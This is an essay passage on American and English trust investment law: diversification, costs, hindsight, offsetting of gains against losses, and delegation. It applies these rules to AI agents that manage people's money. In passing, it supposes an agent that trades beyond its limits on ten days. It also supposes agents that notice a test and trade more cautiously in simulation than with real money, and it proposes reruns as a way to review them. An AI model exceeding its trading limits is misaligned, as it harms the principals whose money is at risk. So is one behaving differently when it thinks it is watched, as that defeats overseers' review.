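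Account size is also a rough measure of risk tolerance. A trust of $1 million can bear more loss than one of $100,000 if both pay out the same amount, but not if the larger one pays out ten times as much. A bank average can hide a badly invested trust among a hundred suitable ones. The data leave out trusts run by relatives, lawyers and private trust companies, and they don't include the mix of assets after 2008, when the agency stopped collecting it.

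The study also looked for rebalancing, which was difficult because the banks reported only once a year. Suppose a trustee starts the year with $50,000 in shares and $50,000 in bonds. Shares rise by 50% by June, the trustee rebalances to $62,500 in each, and shares rise by another 50% by December. The trust ends the year with $93,750 in shares, up 87.5%, although the market rose by 125%. So if trustees rebalance more, their year-end stockholdings should follow the market's return over the full year less closely and its return in the earlier months more closely.

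That is roughly what happened after adoption. Trusts held more stock, and they followed the January-to-September return of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, more closely than before, but not its full-year return. A 1% rise in the index over those nine months went with a 0.77% rise in the value of trusts' stockholdings before the reform and a rise of about 1.08% afterwards. Broader diversification could explain part of the change, but probably not this pattern.

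Trustees seem to have rebalanced only in rising markets, selling shares after gains but not buying them after losses. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff think not buying may have been prudent, because trusts still had to make payments and the beneficiaries' own wealth had probably fallen too. They also allow that trustees may simply have disliked buying shares in a falling market. The evidence on falling markets is limited, since nearly every state had adopted the rule by 2000 and the only earlier down years in the data were 1990 and 1994, both mild.

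An AI agent could buy shares in a crash without fear, but after a large fall it would do better to ask about the principal's circumstances before it trades. The principal may lose a job in the same recession that brings the market down, and the old target allocation is then too risky. An agent that rebalanced mechanically would be buying shares for someone who now needs cash.

There has been little new evidence on American trustees since 2017. *Risk Management and the Prudent Investor Rule* (2020) summarizes the same study for practitioners. The most relevant later work is on Dutch company pension funds. *The impact of trustees' age and representation on strategic asset allocations* (Bauer, Bogman and colleagues, 2020) found that a higher average age on a fund's board lowered the target share of equities by 7 percentage points, after controlling for the fund's characteristics. That is about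 twice the effect of the American reform on stockholdings. Boards with more employer representatives chose more equities. Neither trait has anything to do with what the pensioners need. These results suggest that a duty to suit the beneficiaries leaves plenty of room for trustees' own tastes. AI models may also have their own risk attitudes, so a principal who leaves the level of risk open could get a different portfolio by switching models.

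### The charge that trustees took too much risk

Sterk argued in 2010 that the reforms had "worked too well". They freed trustees to protect beneficiaries against inflation, and trustees moved heavily into shares just before a decade with two crashes. Sterk accepts that no sensible strategy would have avoided losses, but argues that the vague standard made them worse because it gave beneficiaries little protection against trustees who had their own reasons to favor shares. Sterk also doubts that portfolio theory describes markets accurately, but on this view the standard would be a problem even if it did.

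Jeffrey Cooper, who reviewed the article for Jotwell that April, explains that trust companies compete for business by advertising their returns, so they gain from taking more risk while the beneficiaries bear the losses. Sterk also questions whether shares reliably return more than bonds. If investors are less afraid of risk than the theory assumes, or misjudge it, they will pay too much for shares and may not get the extra return.

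Hofri-Winogradow, in *The Stripping of the Trust* (2014), describes the investment reform as part of a wider pattern in which lawyers and trust companies first drafted around the old rules in individual trusts, and legislatures later made the practice law. Hofri-Winogradow argues that such changes tend to move wealth from clients to the firms that serve them, and that legislators should examine them closely before enacting them. AI companies are in a similar position to those lawyers and trust companies when they write the terms on which their own agents take risks with customers' money.

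Sterk disagrees with Schanzenbach and Sitkoff about what trustees are tempted to do. If trustees mostly want to attract clients, an open standard will lead them to take too much risk, and the law should narrow it. If they mostly fear lawsuits, they will take too little risk, and narrowing the standard would bring back that old problem. Both motives are plausible and may affect different trustees. The 2017 study can't settle this because it measures how stockholdings changed, and Schanzenbach and Sitkoff say they don't judge whether the shift was optimal.

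These findings weaken the claim that the law caused the boom in trust stockholdings. The share of trust assets in stock rose by about 15 percentage points over the 1990s, and earlier results attribute at most a third of that to the state statutes. The rest could be due to the influence of the Restatement, a general change in how people invested, or rising prices. The signs of rebalancing also count against Sterk's picture of trustees who took on risk and neglected it. Even so, trust assets fell by almost 25% in 2008, and a widow living on one of the trusts in the middle group would have felt that loss even if her trustee had watched the target range closely.

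The safe harbors that Sterk proposes would give trustees clearer guidance, and an AI developer might well want a similar default for customers who haven't described their plans. Jeffrey Cooper objects that such a rule might have worked very well in the last market cycle but suit the next one badly. American shares have since risen severalfold, so a safe harbor built around the losses of 2000 to 2009 could have cost a young heir a lot of money, though it might still have been the better choice for a widow who needed the money in 2012.

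## Diversification and cost

The widow and the heir need different levels of risk, but neither should bear risks or costs that bring no added benefit. For example, a trustee might put everything into one company, or pay $200 for a service that costs $100 elsewhere. The UPIA addresses these problems in section 3, on diversification, and section 7, on cost.

Section 3 requires a trustee to diversify unless the trustee "reasonably determines" that special circumstances make the trust better off without it. According to the official comment that the Maine Legislature reprinted, the wording comes from the 1959 Restatement, and case law already overwhelmingly supported the duty. The 1992 Restatement moved diversification from its own section into the definition of prudent investing.

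### Risk that nobody pays for

The comment illustrates the duty to diversify with the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Shares in international oil companies fell, while domestic oil producers and coal companies gained. An investor who held all three could offset some of the losses with the gains. An investor who held only the international companies took the whole loss, and had earned nothing extra beforehand for taking that risk. In the comment's words, "nobody pays the investor for owning too few stocks." This kind of risk is uncompensated, whereas investors will bear compensated risk, also called market risk, only for a higher expected return.

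Investors generally earn no extra return for a risk that diversification can remove. Suppose a company's shares offered an extra 3% a year because its only factory might burn down. An investor with two hundred holdings would barely notice the fire, so that investor would get the 3% for almost no added risk. Such investors would buy the shares and push up the price until the extra return was gone. Anyone who owned only that company would then bear the full risk of fire with no extra return for it. A recession is different, because it hurts most companies at once and nobody can diversify it away.

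This reasoning assumes many diversified investors who can trade freely, and Schanzenbach and Sitkoff write only that such risk is "generally" uncompensated. Someone who knows more than the market about a company can profit from a large holding in it, but that profit comes from the knowledge, and a trustee without the knowledge should not expect it.

The comment is less precise about compensated risk. Its example is a start-up technology company, whose shares must offer a higher expected return than those of an established firm. But much of a start-up's risk is specific to that company, such as the chance that its product won't work, and an investor can remove most of this risk by holding fifty start-ups. The market pays investors for the risk that remains, such as the tendency of start-ups to fall together in a bad year. An AI agent that learned from this example that riskier shares pay better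 might buy a single start-up and expect a higher return for it.

The law is firmer about uncompensated risk than about market risk. *Uncompensated risk* (Vernazza and Frank, The Tax Adviser, 2017) quotes the Restatement, under which failing to diversify on a reasonable basis is ordinarily a breach of the duties of caution, care and skill, whereas a trustee's duties about market risk are "not as distinct". Choosing a level of market risk means trading safety against return, and the right balance depends on the beneficiaries. Uncompensated risk brings no extra expected return, so a court can usually condemn it without first working out how much risk the trust can bear.

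### How many holdings are enough

Suppose a trustee divides the money equally among N shares. Each share has volatility s, and each pair has correlation r. The variance of the whole is

variance = s²(1/N + (1 - 1/N)r)

This extends the two-asset formula. Each holding has a weight of 1/N, so its own variance contributes s²/N², and the N holdings together contribute s²/N. There are also N(N - 1) terms for the pairs, counting each pair in both orders. Each equals rs²/N², so they add up to (1 - 1/N)rs². As N grows, the first sum shrinks towards zero and the second grows towards rs².

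With a volatility of 30% for each share and a correlation of 0.25, the formula gives these results:

| Number of equal holdings | Portfolio volatility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% |
| 2 | 23.7% |
| 5 | 19.0% |
| 10 | 17.1% |
| 20 | 16.1% |
| 100 | 15.2% |
| No limit | 15.0% |

If all the shares have the same expected return, holding twenty different shares instead of one nearly halves volatility without lowering expected return. Adding eighty more reduces volatility by less than one further percentage point. No number of shares brings it below 15%, the market risk in this example. To go lower, the trustee has to move money from shares into bonds or cash.

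The comment gives no automatic rule for how much diversification is enough. It quotes the Restatement's view that a small number of well-chosen securities from different industries brings significant advantages, but that trustees should usually diversify further. Cost is the obstacle for a small trust. For a long time, shares were cheapest to buy in lots of 100, and one lot in each of twenty companies at $50 a share costs $100,000. The comment therefore recommends pooled investments such as mutual funds, which let a trust of $20,000 hold small stakes in hundreds of companies.

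### Twenty holdings, one bet

The number of holdings is easy to check, but the correlation between them matters just as much. Suppose a principal tells an AI agent to hold at least twenty investments, with no more than 5% of the money in any of them. The agent buys shares in twenty companies, including chipmakers, cloud companies, data center builders, the utilities that power the data centers and the mines that supply the copper. This satisfies the instruction, but every share price depends heavily on how much technology companies keep spending on AI. If that raises the correlation between the shares from the ordinary 0.25 to 0.8, the account's volatility is 27.0% instead of 16.1%. An account holding only two shares with a correlation of 0.25 would be less volatile than that.

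An agent could end up here without intending to. If it chooses each investment by consulting the same forecast, a single mistake in the forecast lies behind all twenty choices. Past prices may give little warning, because companies that depend on the same future event can move quite separately until it happens. (When one model manages many people's accounts, the same mistake can spread across all of them.)

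Vernazza and Frank describe measures that would catch some of this. The "concentration coefficient" converts a portfolio into the equivalent number of equal holdings. It would be twenty for this account, so it would miss the problem. The average correlation among the holdings would reveal it if past prices already reflected the common dependence. Their firm sells this kind of analysis, and some of their conclusions go too far. They suggest, for example, that 33 of 37 Californian public pension plans may be in breach because their investment policy statements don't mention uncompensated risk or an equivalent term, but a plan can spread its money widely without using the phrase.

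A reviewer could also ask which single event would do the most damage, and estimate the loss. If a collapse in AI spending would halve the price of every share in the account, the agent has exposed half the principal's money to one event. A limit on that loss would be more useful than a minimum number of holdings.

### The Kodak shares

The dispute over Rodney Janes's estate shows how a court treats a concentrated holding in a good company. The facts below come from the opinions of the New York Court of Appeals in *Estate of Janes, Matter of* (1997) and the lower court, the New York Appellate Division, in *Will of Janes, Matter of* (1996).

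Janes, a businessman and former state senator, died in May 1973 and left about $3.5 million, including $2.5 million in shares. His 13,232 Eastman Kodak shares, at about $135 each, made up about 71% of that $2.5 million. His will set up three trusts. Two would pay their income to his widow, Cynthia, who was 72, and the third was for charity. She and a bank were the executors.

On August 9 a bank officer proposed selling some assets, including 800 Kodak shares, to raise cash for taxes and bequests, and keeping the rest until the trusts were ready. The memorandum did not mention the risk of holding so much stock in one company. On September 5 bank officers met Mrs. Janes, who had a high school education and had never had a job. She agreed to the sale of about 1,200 Kodak shares, and the bank never discussed investments with her again.

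Kodak traded at about $139 a share that day. It fell to about $109 by the end of 1973, $63 by the end of 1974 and $40 by March 1978, a longer and steeper fall than the one in Begleiter's account. The bank disposed of only 680 more shares in those years, all in May and June 1978, when the price was near its lowest. By February 1980 the remaining 11,320 shares were worth about $530,000.

The bank argued that a lack of diversification did not make it liable without some further "element of hazard", such as poor management or an unreliable dividend, and that Kodak was an acknowledged blue chip that many mutual funds held. This defense concerns the company's quality, which is little help in deciding how much of it to own. Suppose the other 29% of Janes's shares had been spread evenly over 29 companies. The formula still works for unequal holdings if the sum of the squared weights replaces 1/N.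 Here that sum is 0.71² + 29 × 0.01², or about 0.507, almost the same as for two equal holdings. With the figures used above, volatility would be 23.8%, compared with 15.7% for thirty equal holdings.

The Court of Appeals refused to adopt a fixed rule that failing to diversify is always imprudent or that a company's quality always excuses it. The bank lost on the facts, including its lack of an investment plan. It also had little tax reason to delay selling the shares. Federal law generally resets the tax basis of inherited shares to their value at the owner's death, so a sale at $139 would have produced a gain of only about $4 a share.

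The trial judge held that the bank should have sold the shares by August 9, 1973, and set damages at $6,080,269, the amount the proceeds would have grown to in the bank's own diversified share fund. The Appellate Division instead based damages on the lost capital, calculated as the price on the day the bank should have sold less the price when it finally did. This reduced the award to $4,065,029, and the Court of Appeals agreed. The shares had been worth only about $1.7 million in 1973, so most of the reduced award must have been interest.

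The older statute that governed this case treated a lack of diversification as one fact among many, but section 3 requires a trustee to have a reason for not diversifying.

### Good reasons for keeping a concentration

The comment's first example of special circumstances is tax. Suppose a trust owns $500,000 of one stock that it bought for $50,000. At a tax rate of 20%, selling everything would cost $90,000 in tax, a guaranteed loss of 18% of the stock's value. Keeping some of the stock, or selling it over several years, could easily be better.

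Tax does not settle the question, however. *In the Matter of the James M. McDonald III Trust* (2026), decided by the New York Appellate Division in June, concerned a trust that had received 28,640 shares of J.C. Penney, the department store chain, in December 1973. The bank sold roughly a tenth of the original holding each year and had sold 93% of it by October 1983. Its expert calculated that selling gradually had saved tax compared with selling 90% in 1972. The court said that tax efficiency was "but one factor". It reinstated the beneficiary's claim because the records were consistent with careful management but also with a standard ten-year plan that nobody had adapted to this trust. The court has not found the bank liable, and it applied the older rule, noting that the modern one is "more exacting".

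The comment's other example is a family business. Steven Mignogna and Tara Hagopian Zane describe such a case, *In re Hyde* (2007), in the National College of Probate Judges' *Fall Journal 2020*. Several trusts held large blocks of Finch Pruyn, a family manufacturing company. One class of shares had all the votes but would receive only a cent a share if the company were wound up. The other class would receive the rest and had no votes. Outsiders did not want to buy into this arrangement, and a sale would have brought a low price and heavy tax. The shares also paid considerable dividends. The New York court approved the trustees' decision to keep them.

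The settlor can also rule out diversification. A New Jersey bank had instructions to keep the assets a settlor had put into a trust, but from 2000 it diversified without the consent of the beneficiaries or a court. In 2018 an appeal court upheld an order for the bank to pay $520,000, the amount by which the old holdings would have outgrown the new ones. In a Kansas case, the settlor had instructed Bank of America in a signed letter to keep her Enron shares and had released it from any duty to monitor them. The shares fell from a high of $789,687.50 to less than $4,800, and the court held that the bank owed her nothing. The court added that it would have been better practice for the bank to explain the letter before she signed it and to keep her informed as Enron declined.

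That advice suits an AI agent well. A principal who wants to keep an employer's shares is entitled to, and the agent should comply. But with almost no effort, the agent can report every few months how much of the principal's money depends on the company that also pays their salary.

### Expense that buys nothing

Section 7 allows a trustee to incur only costs that are "appropriate and reasonable" in relation to the assets, the purposes of the trust and the trustee's skills. The comment is blunter ("Wasting beneficiaries' money is imprudent") and describes a duty to minimize costs. Taken literally, that duty would forbid paying for an appraisal before lending against land. The section itself is more sensible because it lets a trustee pay for something useful. Under the Restatement, which the comment quotes, trustees should make "careful cost comparisons, particularly among similar products".

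Small annual charges matter because they compound. At 6% a year, $100,000 grows to about $574,000 in thirty years. If a 1% annual charge reduces the growth to 5%, the result is about $432,000, or a quarter less. Each year of growth at 5% instead of 6% leaves the investor with about 99.1% of what the account would otherwise have held, and over thirty years that compounds to about 75%. The investor owes the charge every year, whether or not the market returns 6%.

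*Tibble v. Edison International*, the pension case on the duty to monitor, concerned charges of this kind. Edison, an energy company, ran a retirement plan in which each worker's pension depended on the growth of an individual account, less expenses. The plan offered "retail" shares in several mutual funds, although it had billions of dollars and could have bought "institutional" shares in the same funds at lower administrative cost. Workers sued in 2007 over six funds. The trial judge ruled for them on three that Edison had added in 2002, finding no evidence that Edison had considered the cheaper shares.

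Edison had added the other three in 1999, and federal pension law gives workers six years to sue. The lower courts held that those claims were too late unless the funds had changed significantly since then. In *Tibble v. Edison Int'l* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Because the duty to monitor investments continues, the workers could sue over any failure to monitor in the six years before their suit. The justices expressed no view on what kind of review Edison owed, so the decision does not hold that buying the costlier shares was imprudent.

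When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, the court held in *Tibble v. Edison International* (2016) that Edison had to re-evaluate its investments periodically and take account of its power to get better terms, particularly where a cheaper product was otherwise substantially identical. The judges quoted the Restatement's line that "cost-conscious management is fundamental to prudence in the investment function", as InvestmentNews noted in *Advisers should heed fiduciary principles in ongoing Tibble 401(k) suit*. The district court then found a breach over 17 funds, and Edison had to pay $13.1 million, according to Fox Business' *Appeals Court Orders $13.1 Million in Damages in Landmark 401(k) Case* (despite the headline, it was the district court that found the breach).

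Cost was easy to judge in *Tibble* because the two products were the same. It is harder to compare a fund that charges 1% for a manager's skill with an index fund that charges 0.1%, because the skill may be worth the extra fee. A trustee who chooses the more expensive fund needs some reason to expect the skill to justify the fee.

### What an AI agent spends

An AI agent that charges no management fee may still be expensive. If it replaces everything in an account once a month, and each sale and each purchase costs 0.1% in commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices, trading costs 2.4% a year. That is more than twice the charge that took a quarter of the money in the earlier example.

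Large orders also move prices against the buyer, an effect known as market impact. If an agent sets out to buy $50,000 of a small company's shares and only $200,000 of them trade in a day, the price will probably rise during the purchase. This cost does not appear on any invoice, but the principal can estimate it by comparing the average price paid with the price when the agent decided to buy.

Frequent trading also makes tax due sooner. The UPIA's comment advises that taxable investors generally do best with a strategy that keeps the tax from turnover low. If an agent invests $100,000 at 6% a year and realizes the gains every year, paying 20% tax on them, the account reaches about $408,000 after thirty years. If it holds the same investments and sells once at the end, about $479,000 remains after tax. In the United States the difference is often larger, because short-term gains are usually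 taxed at a higher rate.

Computing for an AI agent is a new form of cost for trustees. An agent that uses $5 of model time a day costs $1,825 a year, which is about 0.02% of a $10 million portfolio, 1.8% of a $100,000 account and 18% of a $10,000 one. Section 7 requires costs to be reasonable in relation to the assets, so the same research could be prudent for the largest account and wasteful for the smallest. A cheap index fund that the agent checks once a quarter would suit the $10,000 account better.

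The agent's requests also take up the principal's time. Five requests a week, at six minutes each, take 26 hours a year. An agent that never asked anything would save that time but would not learn about a lost job or a planned house purchase. As with an appraisal, a request is reasonable if the answer could change what the agent does. It is worth six minutes of the principal's time to learn when they will need the money, but not to get their approval for every $50 trade.

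## Judging without hindsight, and when gains may offset losses

A trustee can suit the risk to the purpose of the money, diversify, keep costs down and still lose a great deal. Under section 8 of the UPIA, a court judges the trustee by the facts and circumstances when the decision was made "and not by hindsight". The official comment, reprinted by the Maine Legislature, adds that "trustees are not insurers". Maine's general trust code contains the same principle in *Damages in absence of breach*, under which a trustee who has committed no breach is not liable for a loss or for "not having made a profit".

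Suppose an investment has a 90% chance of gaining 10% and a 10% chance of losing 30%, for an expected return of 6%. If a small holding suits the trust, the purchase is sound even if it loses 30%. Likewise, a trustee who bets the whole trust on a horse is imprudent even if the horse wins. That trustee would rarely owe damages, though. Under the Maine Legislature's *Damages for breach of trust*, a trustee in breach owes the greater of the amount needed to restore the trust and the trustee's own profit from the breach, and this trust has lost nothing. A principal whose AI agent wins such a bet has more reason to worry than a court does, because the agent will probably bet again.

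Section 8 protects trustees less than it may seem to. The trustees in *Estate of Collins* lent against land without an appraisal, and they could not defend themselves by saying they hadn't known what the land was worth, because a prudent trustee would have found out. Section 8 also applies to each later decision to keep an investment. If a trustee buys shares in January on good information and does nothing when the company's auditor resigns in March, the trustee has to justify doing nothing given the facts as they stood in March.

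### Why hindsight is hard to avoid

*In re Chamberlain's Estate* (1931), which Schanzenbach and Sitkoff call infamous, concerned a man who died in August 1929 owning shares. The New Jersey judge wrote that the general public, as well as bankers, had known that prices were inflated and that "a crash was almost sure to occur". The judge concluded that the executors should have sold the shares as soon as they took office, and held the loss against them when setting their pay.

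If nearly everyone in August 1929 had known that a crash was coming, few people would have paid that month's prices, and prices would already have fallen. There were warnings in 1929, as there are in most years, and after the October crash it was easy to remember them and forget the forecasts that had been wrong.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it happened. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the event had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than those who weren't, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it.

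Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of hindsight on legal judgments in 1995. They asked one group whether a city should take extra precautions against a flood, and three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify them. A second group considered the same evidence after a flood had happened, and a majority found the city negligent for not taking them. A procedure meant to counter the bias made no significant difference. This is discouraging for section 8, which relies on judges to disregard the outcome.

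The portfolio test gives judges some help in avoiding hindsight, because they no longer start from whichever holding failed. The finding against Rodney Janes's bank is less open to the suspicion of hindsight, because anyone could see in 1973 that 71% of the money in shares was in one company.

### When a gain may reduce the bill

Another rule seems to contradict judging a portfolio as a whole. A trustee who is liable for a loss from one breach of trust cannot offset it with a gain from another, distinct breach. If the two breaches are not distinct, the trustee owes only the net loss. This rule is section 213 of the Restatement (Second), and the Louisiana Legislature's *Balancing losses against gains* enacts it in almost the same words. Section 101 of the Restatement (Third) keeps the rule and allows offsetting only where the misconduct amounts to a single breach.

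A court first uses the portfolio test to decide whether the trustee committed a breach. If so, it then applies the offsetting rule when working out what the trustee owes.

Suppose a trustee puts $100,000 into each of two ventures. The first falls to $60,000 and the second rises to $130,000, while a proper investment would have kept its value.

| What the trustee did | Breaches | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
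| Bought both as parts of a suitable, well-researched plan | None | $0 |
| Bought the first carelessly and the second prudently | One | $40,000 |
| Bought both carelessly, in unconnected decisions | Two | $40,000 |
| Bought both carelessly, in a single decision | One | $10,000 |

In the first row the trustee would owe nothing even if both ventures had failed. In the second row the trust would have made the $30,000 without the breach, so the trustee owes the full $40,000. In the last row the trust would have had neither the gain nor the loss without the breach, so the trustee owes the $10,000 difference.

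The third row is the controversial one, because the trustee pays $40,000 although the two breaches together cost the trust only $10,000. The usual justification is that a profit made with trust money belongs to the beneficiaries from the moment it arises, so a trustee who used it to cover a loss would be paying them with their own money. Offsetting would also encourage further breaches, since a trustee who had made an improper gain of $30,000 could gamble improperly with up to $30,000 more at no personal risk.

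The figures change if a proper investment would have earned 5%. The first venture then fell $45,000 short and the second did only $25,000 better, so the trustee owes $45,000 in the second and third rows and $20,000 in the last. Hindsight is legitimate in this calculation because nobody can measure a loss without knowing what happened. In *Stevens v Hotel Portfolio II UK Ltd* (2025), the UK Supreme Court quoted an earlier ruling that compensation covers a loss which, "using hindsight and common sense", the breach can be seen to have caused. In that earlier case, solicitors had paid out a client's loan about a month too early. The House of Lords held that they might owe nothing, because the client would probably have lost the same money if they had paid on time.

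### What makes two breaches distinct

The comments to section 213 list seven factors, and no single one decides the matter:

- whether the breaches concern the same part of the trust property
- whether they arise from successive dealings
- how much time passed between them
- whether the trustee gave the beneficiaries an accounting in between
- what the trustee did with the property in between
- whether the trustee intended to commit a breach
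- whether a single policy of the trustee produced both

In *Ramsey v. Boatmen's First Nat. Bank* (1996), the Missouri Court of Appeals applied them to the trust of Imogene Ramsey, who was 92 and had no financial training. Her son and the bank were co-trustees. Between 1975 and 1990 the trust invested in twelve property partnerships that he had organized, and it lent him about $155,000 without security before he went bankrupt. The bank thought such partnerships unfit for trusts and had insisted that another family trust sell five of them, which Ramsey's trust bought. The bank never told her any of this.

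The bank argued that all the losses came from a single policy of following her written directions, but the judges held that this did not settle whether gains could offset them. The trust had bought the five partnerships together, so gains on some could reduce the losses on others. The other seven partnerships and the loans involved separate money at different times over fifteen years, so the bank was liable for each loss in full.

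An English court was more generous to the trustee in *Bartlett v Barclays Bank Trust Co Ltd* (1980). The bank, as trustee, held all the shares in a property company and did nothing to stop the company's directors from taking up speculative development. A project in Guildford made a modest profit, part of which went into a site near the Old Bailey, where the company lost heavily. The judge, Brightman, found the bank liable but let it set the Guildford profit against the Old Bailey loss. Both projects came from the same foolish policy, and he thought it unjust to deny the bank this "element of salvage".

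Anthony Stevens tried to extend that reasoning. He had helped a company director named Ruhan secretly buy the company's hotels at a fair price and resell them at a large profit. About £95 million of the profit legally belonged to the company, because Ruhan had made it by abusing his position, but he then lost it all on projects in Qatar. Stevens argued that the company was no worse off than if Ruhan had neither made nor lost the money, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

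The UK Supreme Court did not allow the gain to offset the loss. Lord Briggs, writing for four of the five judges, compared Stevens's argument to that of someone who gives away a car, takes it back and says the owner has lost nothing. It is hard to find a mechanical test that separates this case from *Bartlett*, because in both, proper conduct at the start would have prevented the gain as well as the loss. On Lord Briggs's reading, the bank in *Bartlett* acted in good faith and committed one continuing breach by failing to restrain the directors, while Ruhan committed a second breach when he spent money that already belonged to the company.

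A developer that promises to refund losses from an AI agent's unauthorized trades will face the same question. Suppose an agent exceeds its limits on ten separate days, making $9,000 on six of them and losing $7,000 on the other four. The developer might argue that it owes nothing, because one model made every trade and the customer is $2,000 ahead. Under the trust rule it would probably owe $7,000. The developer's single-model argument resembles the bank's single-policy argument, and if it always succeeded, no two breaches by the same agent could be distinct. Offsetting losses with gains would be fairer if they had all come from a software fault that doubled every order on one morning.

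A disloyal trustee cannot rely on offsetting either. In *Uzyel v. Kadisha* (2010), a California appeal court applied the same test of separate and distinct breaches. It also held that a trustee who breaches the duty of loyalty remains liable even if prudent investing would have called for the same act.

### Good options do not excuse bad ones

*Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022) concerned two pension plans that together had offered more than 400 investments, from which workers chose their own. Some workers sued, partly because the plans included high-cost versions of funds that were available more cheaply. The lower courts dismissed the suit, partly because the plans also offered the low-cost index funds the workers said they wanted.

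The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning and sent the case back. The duty to monitor from *Tibble* covers each investment on the menu, even though the workers make the final choice.

Judging each fund on the menu separately resembles the old practice of judging investments one by one, but it makes sense here because nobody holds the whole menu. When a trustee holds a poor fund and a good one, the same beneficiaries own both, so the good one can make up for the poor one. But a worker who has put $50,000 into the overpriced fund gains nothing from the cheap one that a colleague chose.

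### What a poor return proves

Beneficiaries often see the returns long before any record of how the trustee made decisions. The issue in *Anderson v. Intel Corp. Investment Policy Committee* is whether they can sue on returns alone. Workers allege that Intel's retirement funds put too much into hedge funds and private equity, and that the funds lagged more conventional ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court to Examine ERISA Pleading Standards* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit because the complaint lacked a "meaningful benchmark", a comparable investment with similar aims, risks and potential rewards. The workers had compared Intel's funds with ones that held mostly shares, but Intel's were meant to reduce risk by depending less on the stock market.

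The requirement makes some sense. A fund built to fall 20% when the market falls 40% will usually lag in a rising market, so comparing it with a share index would make it look imprudent in almost every good year. But the requirement also burdens workers, who must write their complaint before they can demand the plan's internal documents and may find nothing similar to compare with an unusual investment. The Intel workers called the benchmark a "poor proxy" for prudence in their brief, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel Workers Savage 401(k) Benchmark Rule in High Court Brief* (2026). The Sixth Circuit has taken the middle position that a benchmark can support a claim but is not essential, because prudence concerns the process.

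The Supreme Court heard argument in the case on October 6 but had not decided it by early December 2026. The justices seemed likely to side with Intel, according to Law360's *Justices Seem To Support End To Intel 401(k) Fund Suit*. The Department of Labor had already backed Intel, as PLANSPONSOR reported in *DOL Backs Intel in 'Meaningful Benchmark' Supreme Court Case*. A ruling for Intel would make it harder to start a suit over poor returns but would not change what prudence requires. Courts that reach the question of prudence still look at how managers made their decisions. Lawyers at Nixon Peabody made this point about a recent Third Circuit ruling on Quest Diagnostics in Law360's *3rd Circ. ERISA Ruling Stresses Process Over Perfect Returns*.

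### Rerunning an AI agent

A court sees one decision and one outcome, and it can't rerun the executors' decisions from August 1929 to find out what else they might have done. A reviewer can come close to doing this with an AI agent if the principal has saved the model, its instructions and everything the agent had read when it made a trade. The reviewer can then restart the agent from that point a thousand times. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the agent won't always make the same trade.

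Suppose an agent managing $100,000 loses $12,000 in a month, and the principal had asked for at most a 1% chance of losing more than $10,000 in any month. A reviewer reruns the agent 1,000 times and tests each resulting portfolio against the same large set of possible markets. In 940 reruns the agent spreads the money widely, and the chance of a loss that large is 0.5%. In the other 60 it puts half the money into one company, and the chance is 25%. The overall chance is

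0.94 × 0.5% + 0.06 × 25% = 0.47% + 1.5% ≈ 2%

That is twice what the principal allowed, and about three-quarters of it comes from 6% of the reruns. The log of the actual month shows which kind of portfolio the agent bought. If the portfolio was diversified, the loss was bad luck, and a trustee in that position would owe nothing under section 8. The principal would still want to fix the agent before it made one of its concentrated bets.

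Rare behavior takes many reruns to find. If an agent does something disastrous 1% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that it won't do so even once in 300 reruns.

The reviewer also needs protection from hindsight. A trust case normally reaches court because somebody lost money, so the judge knows the outcome from the start. An AI agent's principal can instead choose decisions for review at random, including profitable ones, and give the reviewer only what the agent knew at the time. This should work better than telling the reviewer to ignore the outcome.

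Rerunning has serious limits, however. Developers update and withdraw models, and a successor may behave quite differently. If the successor's training data covers the month of the crash, it may avoid the shares that fell, which makes the original agent look careless by comparison. The same problem arises if a rerun agent searches the live internet instead of saved copies of the pages. A principal who wants to rely on reruns has to keep the exact model available, or get the developer to promise to keep it, for as long as a dispute might arise.

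Someone also has to choose which possible markets to include. A set drawn from calm years will understate the danger, and one that a reviewer builds after a crash will probably contain that crash, so the principal should choose the set beforehand. Simulating a whole month of trading is even harder. The result depends heavily on whether the agent would have sold after a 5% fall, and a replay of old prices doesn't show how the market would have responded to the agent's orders.

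Agents may also behave differently if they notice they are being tested. This is less of a problem when replaying a single recorded decision, because the agent receives exactly the same text as before. In a longer simulation, the agent may notice that every order goes through instantly or that the news contains no surprises, and then trade more cautiously than it would with real money. A reviewer can check for this by comparing the reruns with the agent's real history. If the agent made concentrated bets in 6% of its real decisions but almost never in the simulation, the simulation is not measuring the risk the principal took.

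Even a perfect rerun of an agent's decision starts from what the agent had read, while the law also considers what a prudent trustee would have looked up. An agent that lends against land without an appraisal in all 1,000 reruns is consistent, but the loan is still imprudent.

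## Trustees who use AI to invest

An AI system owes nobody a legal duty, so if a trustee relies on one and the trust loses money, the court examines the trustee's conduct. Much depends on how far the trustee has handed over the decisions. A bank officer who asks a chatbot to summarize a company's accounts, then decides whether to buy the shares, has kept the decision and must check the summary like any other source. A family trustee hands over more by hiring an advisory firm that uses AI to pick investments, or by connecting an AI agent to the trust's account and letting it trade.

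Older trust law mostly prohibited trustees from delegating investment decisions. Section 9 of the UPIA, which the West Virginia Legislature's *Delegation of investment and management functions* reproduces, allows delegation if the trustee takes reasonable care in selecting the delegate, setting the scope and terms of the delegation, and periodically reviewing the delegate's work. The delegate, which the act calls an "agent" in a legal sense that predates AI, owes the trust a duty to take reasonable care to comply with those terms. A trustee who meets the conditions is not liable for the delegate's decisions.

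### Can software be a delegate?

Palkowski argues in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* that a trustee probably can delegate investment decisions to an AI system as an "agent" under section 9 of the UPIA. The act does not define "agent", and courts applying section 9 have looked at how the trustee delegated rather than at who did the work. In a 2005 Pennsylvania case, also called *Estate of Cooper* but unrelated to Fermore Cooper's trust, the court held that fiduciaries who meet the three conditions are not responsible for the delegate's investment decisions. Palkowski found no state or federal statute that rules out AI systems.

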